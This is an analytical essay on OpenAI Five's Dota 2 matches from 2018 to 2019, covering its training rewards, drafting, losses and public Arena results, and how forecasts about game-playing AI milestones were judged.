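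The bots used some of the game features that OpenAI allowed poorly. They often placed wards in areas they could already see. At first they avoided Roshan because it usually killed them, so OpenAI randomized its health in training games, which sometimes made it easy to kill. The bots learned to attack it, but then wasted time checking its health.

### The benchmark match

OpenAI tested its bots in a public match in San Francisco on 5 August, before The International. They played against four well-known commentators and analysts, some of whom had briefly played professionally, and David "MoonMeander" Tan, a professional who had won major tournaments. Tan wrote beforehand that he had never lost to a bot and did not intend to lose this time.

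OpenAI Five chose its own heroes for the first two games. It already had an output that estimated its chance of winning at any moment. To judge a line-up, OpenAI gave the network an artificial first frame of a game with those heroes and read off the estimate. With 18 heroes, there are 8,568 possible teams of five, and the 13 heroes left over can form 1,287 opposing teams:

8,568 × 1,287 = 11,027,016 match-ups

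OpenAI calculated the estimate for all of them, then searched for the best choice at each turn of the draft.

| Game | Who chose the bots' heroes | Bots' estimated chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI Five | 95% | bots won in 22 minutes |
| 2 | OpenAI Five | 76.2% | bots won in 25 minutes |
| 3 | the audience | 2.9% | humans won in 36 minutes |

The humans lost the first two games heavily, and both lasted about half as long as usual. Fogged, one of the human players, told PC Gamer that human teams hesitate while they work out whether they are stronger, but the bots knew instantly and attacked (*How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*).

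For the third game, the audience deliberately gave the bots heroes that worked badly together. The bots' estimate of their chance of winning rose to 17 percent at one point, but they lost.

The draft therefore greatly affected the score. Human observers thought the line-ups in the first game were about even, while the bots estimated that they were already very likely to win. The bots' estimates were based on games between bots, so they could have been wrong about games against people, but they favoured the eventual winner in all three games. The bots had also practised only with these 18 heroes, while the humans were used to choosing from 115. Brockman later acknowledged that professionals did not know which combinations were strong in the smaller pool.

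Four days later, OpenAI Five played a private match against Team Secret, then fourth in the professional rankings. It won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. Brockman explained that Secret had adjusted to the bots' style. He revealed the result on 21 August, the day before The International match, and said the bots had also lost to several non-professional teams the previous week. These losses were good reason to doubt forecasts of a win based on the San Francisco match.

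### Two losses in Vancouver

OpenAI was not confident either. Brown reported that before the first game, Brockman told The Verge that people at the company generally thought the bots had less than a 50 percent chance of winning. In interviews after the first loss, Raiman and Brockman both put the estimate at 30 to 40 percent.

The bots' first opponents, on 22 August, were paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team that had already been eliminated from The International. The game lasted 52 minutes. Three of the bots began by walking in circles, but the team of bots then won most of the fights and finished with more kills, 45 to 41, according to Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018).

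But kills don't decide a game of Dota 2. PaiN collected more gold and destroyed more towers, while the bots lingered outside Roshan's lair and used some of their strongest spells with few or no enemies nearby. These spells recharge slowly, so a team that wastes one may not have it for the next big fight. PaiN won the last big fight and destroyed the ancient.

Overnight, OpenAI reduced the bots' rewards for intermediate achievements such as kills and gold, hoping they would focus more on winning. The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) reports that the bots started more aggressively the next day against a group of Chinese stars, all current or former professionals and three of them former teammates. The bots led 9–4 in kills early on, and the game was about even after 23 minutes. They then lost two towers while fighting Roshan, fell far behind in gold and lost the game after 46 minutes.

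A commenter in gwern's discussion of the match pointed to a moment about 40 minutes in when all five bots were alive and only one human was. A good team would have used that time to destroy the barracks, buildings that protect the base and whose loss strengthens the enemy's creeps. Instead, two bots chased the surviving player away from the base. They caught him, but only three bots were left to attack the barracks, and the humans soon paid gold to revive their heroes and drove the attackers off.

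PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) also noted that both human teams trapped bots in situations they had not learned to escape. The bots' instant view of the map and quick reactions helped them win fights, but not judge which fights were worth having.

OpenAI wrote that the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The scores and the length of the games partly support this. The bots' own estimates of their chances are not good evidence for it, because Brockman admitted that this output had become unreliable after OpenAI stopped training it.

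### The late change of courier

The bots had only four days of training with an ordinary courier before the first game. OpenAI made the change on 18 August because many viewers felt that games with five invulnerable couriers were not real Dota. Those couriers had given the bots a constant supply of healing items, so the bots had learned to keep attacking when a normal team would have had to retreat. The change therefore disrupted the style of play that had won in San Francisco.

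OpenAI expected the change to lower the bots' performance for a while, but did not believe it had caused the losses. Raiman was less sure, and told Synced that the bots might not have fully adapted. The change probably hurt them, but the match against Team Secret, a top team, supports OpenAI's view that it was not decisive. The bots still had five couriers and the advantage of drafting in that match, and Team Secret beat them twice after seeing how they played.

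In October, the bots beat a professional team, Team Lithium, in all three games of a private match. Two of the games used the line-ups from The International. By then the bots had had more time to get used to a single courier, but OpenAI had also more than tripled the size of their network, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the wins.

### How the June forecast turned out

OpenAI missed its target, and Brockman's own description of the test makes that hard to dispute. After the first loss, he told The Register that the test was whether the bots could beat a professional team that week. The bots lost again the next day and played no third game.

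Even if the bots had won, there would have been a dispute over whether the win met the condition. OpenAI had promised to limit only the choice of heroes, but the bots played without illusions, Bottle and Divine Rapier. OpenAI and the organisers had also decided, to save time, that neither team would draft its own heroes. This removed an important part of a professional match, though it probably helped the humans.

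The June statement gave no probability, so it has no Brier score. The later estimate of 30 to 40 percent would score between 0.09 and 0.16, far better than the Metaculus forecasters' 0.79 on a similar question. OpenAI's private expectations were therefore more modest than its public ambition.

OpenAI's optimism in June was reasonable. Brockman told The Verge that the bots usually started out level with a new group of opponents and overtook them a week or two later. In 2017, the one-on-one bot had gone in a month from barely beating a semi-professional to beating top professionals. The wins over Team Lithium came about six weeks after The International, which suggests that OpenAI was too optimistic about the date but right that its method could reach professional level.

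Gwern saw "patchy understanding" and "inexplicable blindspots" in the bots' play, but gave them decent odds of winning at the next International. OpenAI's researchers told Synced they planned for the bots to play a match with no restrictions later in 2018 or early in 2019. The hero pool was still restricted when the bots played the world champions in April 2019.

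## OpenAI Five against the world champions, April 2019

OpenAI's next public match came eight months after its bots lost both games at The International. On 13 April 2019, in San Francisco, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against OG, the team that had won that tournament. The bots won the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

OG were the reigning champions but probably not the strongest team that month. Anathan "ana" Pham had only recently rejoined them (LiquidDota, *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*), and Irpan pointed out that a ranking based on tournament results placed them about 11th. Irpan thought the ranking hardly mattered, because a system that can beat semi-professionals usually needs only more training to beat professionals.

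### The two games

For the first game, OG chose heroes they hoped would exploit the bots' supposed weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen played Riki, an assassin, in the middle lane, an unusual place for that hero. Sébastien Debs used Viper to kill the bots' creeps before they could join the fighting.

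The bots made the first kill within ten seconds and soon estimated their chance of winning at above 80 percent. About five minutes in, OG quickly killed three of the bots' heroes, and the estimate fell. After 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019). Around then, the bots killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered in the middle lane and advanced, with their estimated chance of winning at 95 percent. They won another important fight at 32 minutes and then broke into OG's base. OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said afterwards that he had thought his team had the first game "for sure".

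The bots often paid gold to revive a dead hero immediately, even early in the game. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* says this surprised OG and kept up the pressure. But Synced's *Humans Call GG! OpenAI Five Bots Beat Top Pros OG* (2019) lists badly timed revivals among the bots' remaining faults, and Irpan could not tell whether the habit was a discovery or just odd play.

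In the second game, the bots began destroying OG's barracks at 17 minutes. A minute later they led by 25,000 gold and 31 kills, a gap that Synced called rare in professional games, and OG soon surrendered. gwern found the match impressive but a little disappointing as a test, because OG never put the bots far enough behind to show whether OpenAI had fixed the poor long-term planning the bots had shown in 2018.

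If two teams are equally strong, one of them will win the first two games half the time, and it will be a particular one of them a quarter of the time. The match alone is therefore weak evidence that the bots were better than OG. But OpenAI revealed that they had also beaten other professional teams in private, and Berner and colleagues list every game:

| Date | Opponent | Games won | How the teams got their heroes |
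|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 of 3 | two set line-ups, one draft |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 of 4 | one set line-up, one draft, two with identical heroes |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 of 3 | two drafts, one "reverse" draft |
| April 2019 | OG | 2 of 2 | drafts |

A system that was equally likely to win or lose each game would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all 12, so luck is a poor explanation for the results. That figure doesn't measure how much better the bots were than OG, because the bots and their opponents changed over those six months.

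OpenAI (2019) called its system the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game, and the first to beat esports professionals on a livestream. The second claim presumably excludes the bot that beat Dendi on stage in 2017 because that game was one-on-one.

### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five started with random actions and learned by playing against itself, whereas AlphaStar began by imitating people. The only human data in OpenAI Five's training was the items that players usually buy, which OpenAI used to vary the bots' purchases.

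To choose opponents from among the system's older versions, Berner and colleagues gave each one a score, q, and made its chance of selection proportional to eᑫ, so a version with a score one point higher was about 2.7 times as likely to play. An old version's score fell when it lost to the current version and stayed the same when it won, so versions that had become easy to beat gradually dropped out.

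Winning earned each hero 5 points. To help the system work out which of its actions mattered, OpenAI also rewarded things that experienced players consider useful. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, and the whole team gained 6 for destroying a barracks. OpenAI made three adjustments to these rewards:

- It subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes, so one team's gain was always the other's loss.
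- It reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play, because heroes earn far more late in a game. A gain of 1,000 gold was worth 6 points at the start but only about 1.3 after half an hour.
- It shared rewards within the team, to a degree it called "team spirit".

If ρᵢ is what a hero earned, ρ̄ the team's average and τ the team spirit, the hero received

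rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started with τ at 0.3, which made it easier for each hero to learn basic skills, and raised τ to 1 as training went on.

OpenAI also lengthened the system's horizon, roughly how far ahead it took rewards into account, from one minute to 14. In a separate test, extending the horizon of skilled bots from three minutes to between six and twelve improved their play. The bots' mistakes in 2018 had often come from choosing fights that did not help them win, and the longer horizon may have corrected part of this.

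The same training run lasted from 30 June 2018 until after the OG match, although both the game and the network kept changing. To avoid starting again each time, OpenAI used a technique it called "surgery". Suppose part of the network calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, and OpenAI wants to add a third, such as the time until a monster reappears. It changes the calculation to

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + 0 × x₃

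When OpenAI added a new input to the network, the input's weight started at zero, so the network's output stayed the same and the bots kept their skill. Training then moved the weight away from zero if the input was useful. OpenAI introduced new actions in a few training games and gradually extended them to all games. It made more than 20 of these changes, called surgeries, in ten months, and switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before playing OG.

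By then, the bots had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from 10,000 before The International. Training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10²² calculations. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. This total covers only the machines that adjusted the network, which accounted for about 30 percent of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the bots' actions.

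OpenAI attributed OpenAI Five's improvement since 2018 to training with eight times as much computing power. The new bots beat the ones from The International in 99.9 percent of games, although they played on the current version of Dota 2, which the old bots had not been trained on.

OpenAI had used surgery to alter the original network during training instead of restarting after every change. After the match, it trained another system from scratch with the final settings. This took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of the original total, and the new system beat the old one more than 98 percent of the time.

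### What the bots saw and did

OpenAI Five received its information as numbers describing up to 189 units, including their positions and recent changes in health. The numbers came through an interface that Valve built for programs, which applies the fog of war, so The Register's report that OpenAI Five could see the whole map is misleading. OpenAI used numbers instead of video because drawing every frame would have multiplied the cost of training, and because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision.

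The bots took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event. This delay came from how the system worked. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the bots looked at it once every four frames. The game then ran for four more frames while the network chose its next action. A response therefore came between five and eight frames after an event, depending on when in the four-frame window it happened:

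5/30 second = 167 milliseconds, and 8/30 second = 267 milliseconds

Berner and colleagues compare this reaction time with about 250 milliseconds for people in simple laboratory tests, and accept that players probably react more slowly during a real game. A commenter on Hacker News likewise objected that people need about 400 milliseconds when they must first decide whether to respond, and added that the bots could target any point without moving a mouse. Irpan, who watched the match, thought the reactions looked like those of a person with very good mechanics. The bots reacted at closer to human speed than the 2017 one-on-one bot had, but they still had an advantage.

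Each hero had its own copy of the same network, with its own memory. Before each copy chose an action, the network combined part of the processed input from all five. Another Hacker News commenter, replying to complaints about the bots' perfect teamwork, was therefore not quite right to say that they had no way to communicate. But their teamwork probably owed more to identical training and to seeing nearly the same information.

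Programmers had written fixed rules for several decisions:

- the order in which heroes improved their abilities
- which items they bought, and when
- which items they kept ready for use and which they stored
- where the courier went

Synced complained that the bots still had little idea how to use couriers, but the fault was in the script OpenAI used to control the couriers. Berner and colleagues think the system could have become stronger by learning to make the scripted decisions itself. They kept the script because the bots were already winning.

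### Seventeen heroes and the draft

The match used the then-current version of Dota 2 and an ordinary courier. Teams drafted from 17 heroes, one fewer than in 2018, because an update had greatly changed the abilities of the hero Lich. The rules excluded summons and illusions, which are extra units a player can control alongside the hero.

Sources disagree about the reason for these restrictions. The Game Haus (2019) reported that the ban on illusions was meant to stop the bots from gaining an unfair advantage. Berner and colleagues say they left out items that let a player control several units to avoid "added technical complexity". Their account is more reliable because they built the system, but precise control of many units might well have given the bots the kind of advantage that AlphaStar's critics objected to.

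Synced and Upcomer also reported bans on Bottle and Divine Rapier, two items missing from the 2018 games. OpenAI had taught the bots to use both by the end of November 2018. Either the organisers banned items the bots could already use, or the two outlets repeated the previous year's rules.

The small hero pool allowed OpenAI to draft by calculation, much as it had in 2018. There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17, and 792 ways to choose the opposing five from the remaining 12. Irpan doubled the product, presumably to count separately which side of the map each team plays on:

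C(17,5) × C(12,5) × 2 = 6,188 × 792 × 2 = 9,801,792

Berner and colleagues give half that number, 4,900,896. That is enough if each line-up specifies which heroes play on which side, because one team's chance of winning also gives the other's. Either way, a computer can estimate the result of every line-up in advance.

The drafting program worked backwards from these estimates. For the last pick, it calculated which remaining hero would give the choosing team the best chance of winning. It used that result to find the best choice for the pick before, and so on back to the first. At each turn, it chose the hero that left the bots best off if their opponents also chose as well as possible.

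Before hero selection in the first OG game, the program estimated the bots' chance of winning at 52.8 percent. The estimate rose to 65.1 percent after OG's first pick, which The Game Haus identifies as Earthshaker. The bots valued this hero much less than people do because they had trouble with the geometry of one of his abilities. The estimate came from games between bots, so it partly reflected how badly bots played Earthshaker and could not account for an OG player's ability to play him better.

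With 115 heroes, the number that press reports gave for the full game, the same count gives

C(115,5) × C(110,5) × 2 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁶

This is almost four billion times as many line-ups. A computer evaluating a million per second would finish the smaller set in ten seconds and the larger one in about 1,200 years. OpenAI would have needed another method for the full game, such as a network trained to draft or a search that skipped unpromising choices. Irpan was sure this could be done but saw it as one more obstacle.

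The restriction also made much of OG's preparation less useful. With about 100 heroes missing, many of the usual counters were gone, and a combination too risky for a normal tournament might be the best available. A commenter in gwern's discussion of the match doubted that any professional team would study the restricted version without a large prize, since that would take time from practice for real tournaments.

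But the bots could win without drafting better, at least against teams below OG's level. In January they won two games against SG Esports in which both teams had the same five heroes, and another with a set line-up. They also beat Alliance after a "reverse" draft, which probably means that each team played the heroes its opponent had chosen.

### Training with more heroes

After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training bots with up to 25 heroes. The bots reached a rating of about 5,000 with the new heroes, better than roughly 95 percent of players but well below professionals. They were still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG, so OpenAI went back to the smaller pool of heroes. It did not know why progress was slow. The network may have been too small, or the new heroes may have needed different opponents or more time to catch up with those the bots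 already played well.

In a later, more encouraging experiment, Berner and colleagues trained new systems from scratch with hero pools of different sizes and compared how quickly they improved. With 80 heroes, learning was about 0.8 times as fast as with 17. By their definition of speed, a system with 80 heroes would need 25 percent more training to reach the same level (1/0.8 = 1.25), but they put the extra at about 20 percent.

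If that slowdown had stayed the same to the end of training, learning 80 heroes would have taken relatively little compute. Adding 25 percent to the 150 petaflop/s-days used by the system that OpenAI retrained after the match gives about 190, a quarter of what the original had used. But the experiment covered only early training, at a much smaller scale, and Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown could get worse later. They also tested every system with the same five heroes to make the comparison fair. The result shows that learning 80 heroes did little harm to the bots' play with those five, but not how well they played the other 75, and the 25-hero attempt had run into trouble with its added heroes.

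### Did the restricted game count?

Several commenters in gwern's discussion argued that the bots had not beaten professionals at Dota 2. One called the win "somewhat hollow". Put together, their argument runs:

1. In professional Dota 2, teams draft from the full pool, and choosing heroes well is a large part of the strategy.
2. The 17 heroes suited the bots' style, which was to group together and force their way through the enemy's buildings.
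3. OG had hardly practised the 17-hero game, while the bots had practised little else.
4. A win in a game without the full draft, the usual counters or a well-prepared opponent does not show that the bots could win with them.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second depends on the judgement of one commenter, who said that the usual answer to such a style is "split pushing", in which fast heroes avoid the main army and attack buildings elsewhere, and that the heroes needed for this were missing. This is plausible, but nobody tested it. The third is probably true. Human teams had adjusted to OpenAI's bots before, as Team Secret did in 2018, and N0tail's comments also support it, though players often say such things after a defeat. He was certain that OG would win at least one of five more games, and expected that with 50 games they would start to win "very very reliably".

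Defenders of the result thought the restrictions had saved training time rather than hiding something the bots couldn't learn. When a critic argued that the number of possible hero combinations put the full game out of reach, gwern replied that after the one-on-one bot, people could have said the same about five-on-five games, drafting and ordinary couriers. OpenAI had since added all three. OpenAI also said that the trouble with 25 heroes was "fundamentally solvable". On Hacker News, another defender listed what the bots had learned even in the restricted game, including when to retreat, where to place wards and how to position themselves in a fight.

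That list should not include the choice of items and abilities, which OpenAI had scripted. The bots also could not control several units and had no workable way to draft from the full hero pool, even if OpenAI could have added these abilities. The critics are therefore right that the system that played OG could not have beaten professionals at the full game, because it could not play the full game. The defenders' case is about what the same method could have achieved with more work. OpenAI's record of removing restrictions makes that case believable, but the 25-hero attempt is a reason for caution.

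The most direct test would be to train a system on every hero and item and have it play a long series against a top team under tournament rules. If the system reached professional level with about a quarter more training, the restrictions would have been mainly a way to save time. If it still played the newer heroes only as well as good amateurs do, despite a larger network and much more training, the critics would have the better explanation.

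OpenAI could have tested more cheaply how much OG's lack of practice mattered by keeping the April bots and the 17 heroes and paying a professional team to prepare for several weeks. If that team still lost most of its games, unfamiliarity with the bots would be a weak explanation for OG's defeat. Instead, OpenAI retired the bots from professional competition after the match, so OG did not get the 50 games N0tail had mentioned. Five days after the match, OpenAI let the public play against the bots.

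## The public games in which OpenAI Five was beaten

OpenAI opened its system to the public from the evening of Thursday, 18 April 2019, until midnight on Sunday, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. Anyone with an account on Steam, Valve's online game service, could play against the bots or alongside them. The rules were much like those of the match against OG, with 17 heroes and no illusions. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had known clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot, but "we don't know to what extent the same is true of OpenAI Five".

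### Two ways to count the wins

Human teams started 7,257 competitive games. The bots won 4,075 outright, the humans abandoned 3,140, and the humans won 42. Berner and colleagues counted the abandoned games as wins, since the bots themselves never gave up:

(4,075 + 3,140) ÷ 7,257 = 99.4%

Without the abandoned games, the rate is slightly lower:

4,075 ÷ (4,075 + 42) = 99.0%

Neither figure is clearly the right one. Many people quit when they were losing, and it is reasonable to count those games as wins for the bots. But some left straight after an unfavourable draft, before the game began, and a few probably had technical or personal reasons. Because some players quit after bad drafts, the humans in the completed games had better heroes than usual, so 99.0 percent may understate how well the bots would have done if everyone had played on. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4%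 of players in public matches* mixes the two counts by pairing 4,075 wins with a 99.4 percent win rate.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 15,019 people took part in the competitive mode. They formed 3,193 teams, which played an average of 2.3 games each. The strength of these teams is harder to determine. OpenAI's developers said they had no information about the players' ratings beyond what was public. Jeffrey, in *OpenAI's Dota 2 agents display their dominance over mere mortals*, found the score unsurprising against amateurs.

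According to GamesBeat, the 115 people who beat OpenAI Five in competitive games had an average rating of 6,500, well above the 5,500 that marked the 99th percentile in 2018.

### Who beat the bots

The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes and led 34 to 24 in kills. It also mentions allegations of cheating, apparently against the human players, but gives no details and does not say whether anyone confirmed them. Even if that win was invalid, humans won 41 other games.

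After 1,000 games, only three teams had beaten the bots. If that means three losses, the bots lost 0.3 percent of the first 1,000 games and 0.6 percent of the rest. This is weak evidence that people were learning, because if the 42 losses had fallen at random over the event, three or fewer would have landed in the first 1,000 games about 15 percent of the time.

The losses were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games OpenAI Five lost, and that three others won three in a row. The team with ten wins got them consecutively, and Player.One names "ainodehna" as its leader.

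Sources disagree about how many teams beat OpenAI Five. Player.One reported 22 just after the event, while Berner and colleagues later gave 29. The higher number doesn't fit the reported streaks. The four most successful teams had at least 19 wins between them, which leaves at most 23 for the other 25 teams, too few for each to have won once. Perhaps Berner and colleagues counted a team as new whenever it changed a player, while the press counted it as the same team. On either count, one team won almost a quarter of the games the bots lost.

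### How one team won ten games in a row

Creeps advance along three paths called lanes, which defensive towers guard. The winning team used split-pushing, which means threatening towers in several lanes so that the enemy has to divide its forces, as Harsono explains in *Dota 2 Split Pushing Guide*. ONE Esports describes how the team did it:

1. The players advanced along the lanes and avoided team fights with the bots.
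2. They killed the bots' creeps before these could reach the human base. Under a rule called backdoor protection, buildings are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby. The bots could therefore walk into the base as a group and still do little damage.
3. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack a building and then get away.
4. They bought items that increase damage to buildings. Once the bots' ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly, because the bots did not react in time to protect it.

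This kept the bots out of fights, where they were strongest. Dotabuff (2019) attributed their win over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack together and how long a hero could survive in a fight. Those decisions help little against an opponent who has already left. Kills also mattered less. The bots apparently made 68 in one of the games they lost.

Self-play probably explains part of the weakness. In a Reddit thread during the event, which gwern archived, an OpenAI developer said that the system greatly underestimated how strong its group attacks were against people because it had played only against itself. In training, the defenders had always been as good at team fights as the attackers. By the same reasoning, if neither side often split up in training, the bots had little practice at stopping opponents who did.

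A player in the thread asked whether a system that improves in small steps could ever move from attacking as a group to split-pushing. A developer replied that nobody could measure the distance between the two strategies for the network, so they might not be far apart.

People had already noticed parts of the problem by August 2018, when PC Gamer reported that human players had escaped the bots several times by turning invisible and that OpenAI was working on this weakness. OG had tried similar tactics with Viper and Riki, who can become invisible, but WIN.gg reported that the bots consistently outplayed them once they began looking for team fights. The Arena team may have done better than OG because it refused those fights throughout the game.

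The streak is also relevant to the dispute about the hero pool. The team split-pushed even though, according to a commenter in gwern's discussion of the OG match, the 17 available heroes did not include the ones needed for it. With the full pool, the team could have chosen heroes better suited to the strategy, so the restriction probably protected the bots, though not completely.

### Why the bots did not adapt

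After losing several games in this way, the bots could not try a different approach, as a human team would have, because OpenAI had exported a fixed copy of the network a few days earlier and did not update it during the event. One player said, "the bots are locked, they are not learning, but we humans are". Packt Hub quoted this but said that the bots were learning continually. The developers' answers show that the player was right.

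The original network was still training against itself elsewhere. The developers did not plan to bring in a newer copy, because the improvement would have been too small to justify the risk of a technical fault. The system also did not train on any games against people. One developer said that millions of games between bots would have "drowned out" the games from the Arena. GamesBeat reports that the entire event, including games with people and bots on the same team, produced about as much play as 12 minutes of training.

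Ten defeats would therefore have made almost no difference to the network, even with learning switched on. To correct the weakness, OpenAI would have had to give those defeats far more weight or design training games that recreated the situation, as it had done to teach the bots to attack Roshan.

Some weaknesses lay outside the learned part of the system. Players reveal invisible heroes mainly with consumable items, and OpenAI had scripted when the bots bought them. The network also did not receive everything a person can see. One player noticed that the bots walked into Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, and left only after it hurt them, because the interface did not give them the spell's location. A developer agreed that the team had missed some of the available information.

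Greg Brockman of OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, he called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but said that OpenAI Five could learn many other things, including how to deal with invisibility.

### What an average leaves out

A win rate of 99.4 percent suggests any given team had about a 0.6 percent chance of winning a game. If the team with the streak had only that chance, its probability of winning ten particular games in a row would have been about 4 in 10²³. That team must have had a much better chance than the average opponent.

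GamesBeat gives one more figure that helps to separate the opponents: teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. If this is their combined rate, they played about 175 games (42 ÷ 0.24), and the overall record breaks down as follows:

| Opponents | Games | Bots' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that never won | about 7,080 | 100% |
| Teams that won at least once | about 175 | 76% |
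| All teams | 7,257 | 99.4% |

The 76 percent comes partly from how the table sorts teams. If two equally good teams each played once and only one won, by luck, the winner is in the second row and the loser is in the first. But luck is a poor explanation for the streak of ten wins. A team with a 24 percent chance in each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. A team would need about a 93 percent chance in each game to have even a 50 percent chance of winning ten in a row.

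An average can hide an opponent like this because it depends on how often the bots meet one. Let w be the share of games against teams that know an exploit, q the bots' chance of winning those games, and p their chance of winning the others. Their average win rate is then

(1 − w)p + wq

Suppose the bots win 99.9 percent of ordinary games but only 10 percent of games against teams that know the exploit, and that such teams play one game in a hundred. The average is

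0.99 × 99.9% + 0.01 × 10% = 99.0%

This is the same as the Arena rate without abandoned games. If every team then learned the exploit, the average would fall to 10 percent even with the bots unchanged. AlphaStar's ladder rating has the same limitation, because it summarised games against many opponents who had little chance to study a particular agent.

Performance against prepared opponents therefore has to be measured separately. A few strong teams could play the same fixed bots for weeks, with a record kept of how many games each team needed to find a winning strategy and how often that strategy worked afterwards. The Arena came closer to this than any earlier public test of OpenAI Five, because OpenAI did not replace the bots after players found a weakness. But it lasted only a little over three days, and most teams played only a few games.

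### Was OpenAI Five robust?

Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue every weakness in OpenAI Five, but nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with hand-written rules. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems "robust and hard to subvert".

The narrower claim is well supported. At The International in 2017, visitors beat the one-on-one bot many times in a single night using only simple tricks. Players won only 42 games against OpenAI Five, even though they shared their findings on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service, and one person spent nearly 30 hours in the Arena. The winners were far better than average players, which suggests that split-pushing against the bots took considerable skill even for those who knew the idea.

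Brockman's broader conclusion is too strong. Most people struggled to beat the bots, but within four days one team had found a way to beat them repeatedly. A system isn't hard to subvert just because few people have learned how, especially when those people can teach others.

Critics took the defeats as proof that the bots could not adapt. Brockman replied, in a comment that Packt Hub quoted, that the critics kept changing their complaint. After The International they had said that OpenAI Five could not do strategy, and when more training improved its results, they said that it could not adapt. He had a point about the first complaint, since the bots had gone from losing to professional teams to beating the world champions. But that improvement took eight more months of training, and the new criticism was about adapting between one game and the next. The critics were right about that, because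 OpenAI had built a system that did not learn from its opponents.

Before the event, gwern proposed judging OpenAI Five "really damn good" if players around the world, working together, could neither drag the bots into long games nor beat them with some trick. Almost all the teams failed, but one clearly succeeded. The result is consistent with OpenAI Five being far better than nearly everyone who played it but still having a serious weakness.

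Further training might have closed that gap. OpenAI later trained a stronger system from scratch, but this doesn't show whether the gap would have closed, because OpenAI measured the new system's strength against the Arena version, which preferred to fight as a group. The public could not test it either. OpenAI had no plans to keep public access open after the weekend, partly because every update to Dota 2 would have left the bots further out of date.

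## Whether the forecasts came true

Metaculus had administrators to settle its "impressive defeat" question, but nobody was responsible for settling the forecasts in the researchers' survey. Since 2019, several people have informally judged whether the survey's StarCraft milestone was met, and they disagree. One of them changed his mind within two days. For Dota 2, the forecasts to check are OpenAI's target for August 2018 and the general prediction that a machine would beat the best teams.

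### How people judged the StarCraft milestone

After DeepMind announced its Atari system in 2020, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, said she thought AI was "close on Starcraft" but knew of nothing that had resolved the prediction exactly as stated. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (October 2020) estimated that programs had taken about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level. The two judgements are compatible, since the predicted milestone requires wins against the best players.

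Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged which of the survey's 32 milestones AI had met by February 2023. He counted ten, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers surveyed had expected about nine. StarCraft was one of the ten when he published the scores on 1 March.

Alexander, who was grading the same survey for his essay, disagreed. The last result he knew of was AlphaStar's rating above 99.8 percent of players, but not above the champions, and he had seen no progress since 2019. He accepted that a year of concerted effort might change this, but thought it speculative to assume it would.

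Levermore's first verdict makes sense if "the best human players" means professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten in more than half of its games. After Alexander's objection, he decided the phrase probably meant the very best. He understood that AlphaStar had won two of three games against Serral, but only because Serral played under heavy restrictions, so he changed the milestone to unmet. He also believed that AlphaStar had reached a top-20 score. DeepMind's figures don't support that, since about 63 European players ranked above its best agent.

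Another commenter thought it "reasonable to go either way". They agreed that AlphaStar had neither beaten the best players more than half the time nor worked from video. But DeepMind had deliberately slowed it down, and the commenter saw no reason why a program without a speed limit couldn't beat the best players, or why a lab couldn't train another network to convert the screen image into the data AlphaStar used. On this view, the answer depends mostly on whether the question implied a realistic speed limit and on how much evidence "feasible" requires.

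In the published essay, Alexander lists StarCraft as not achieved. He counts six milestones that the researchers expected too early and six that they expected too late, and concludes that they had no consistent bias. StarCraft must be among those expected too early, because he gives its forecast date as 2020. If he had accepted the December 2018 wins, the count would have been five too early and seven too late, and his conclusion would still have held.

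### A stricter question on Metaculus

SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 asked on Metaculus when an AI would defeat one of the top ten StarCraft II players. The question opened on 17 November 2019, closed on 30 November 2023 and had 154 forecasters. It resolved on 12 December 2023 as "more than 30 Nov 2023", meaning that no AI had defeated a top-ten player while the question was open.

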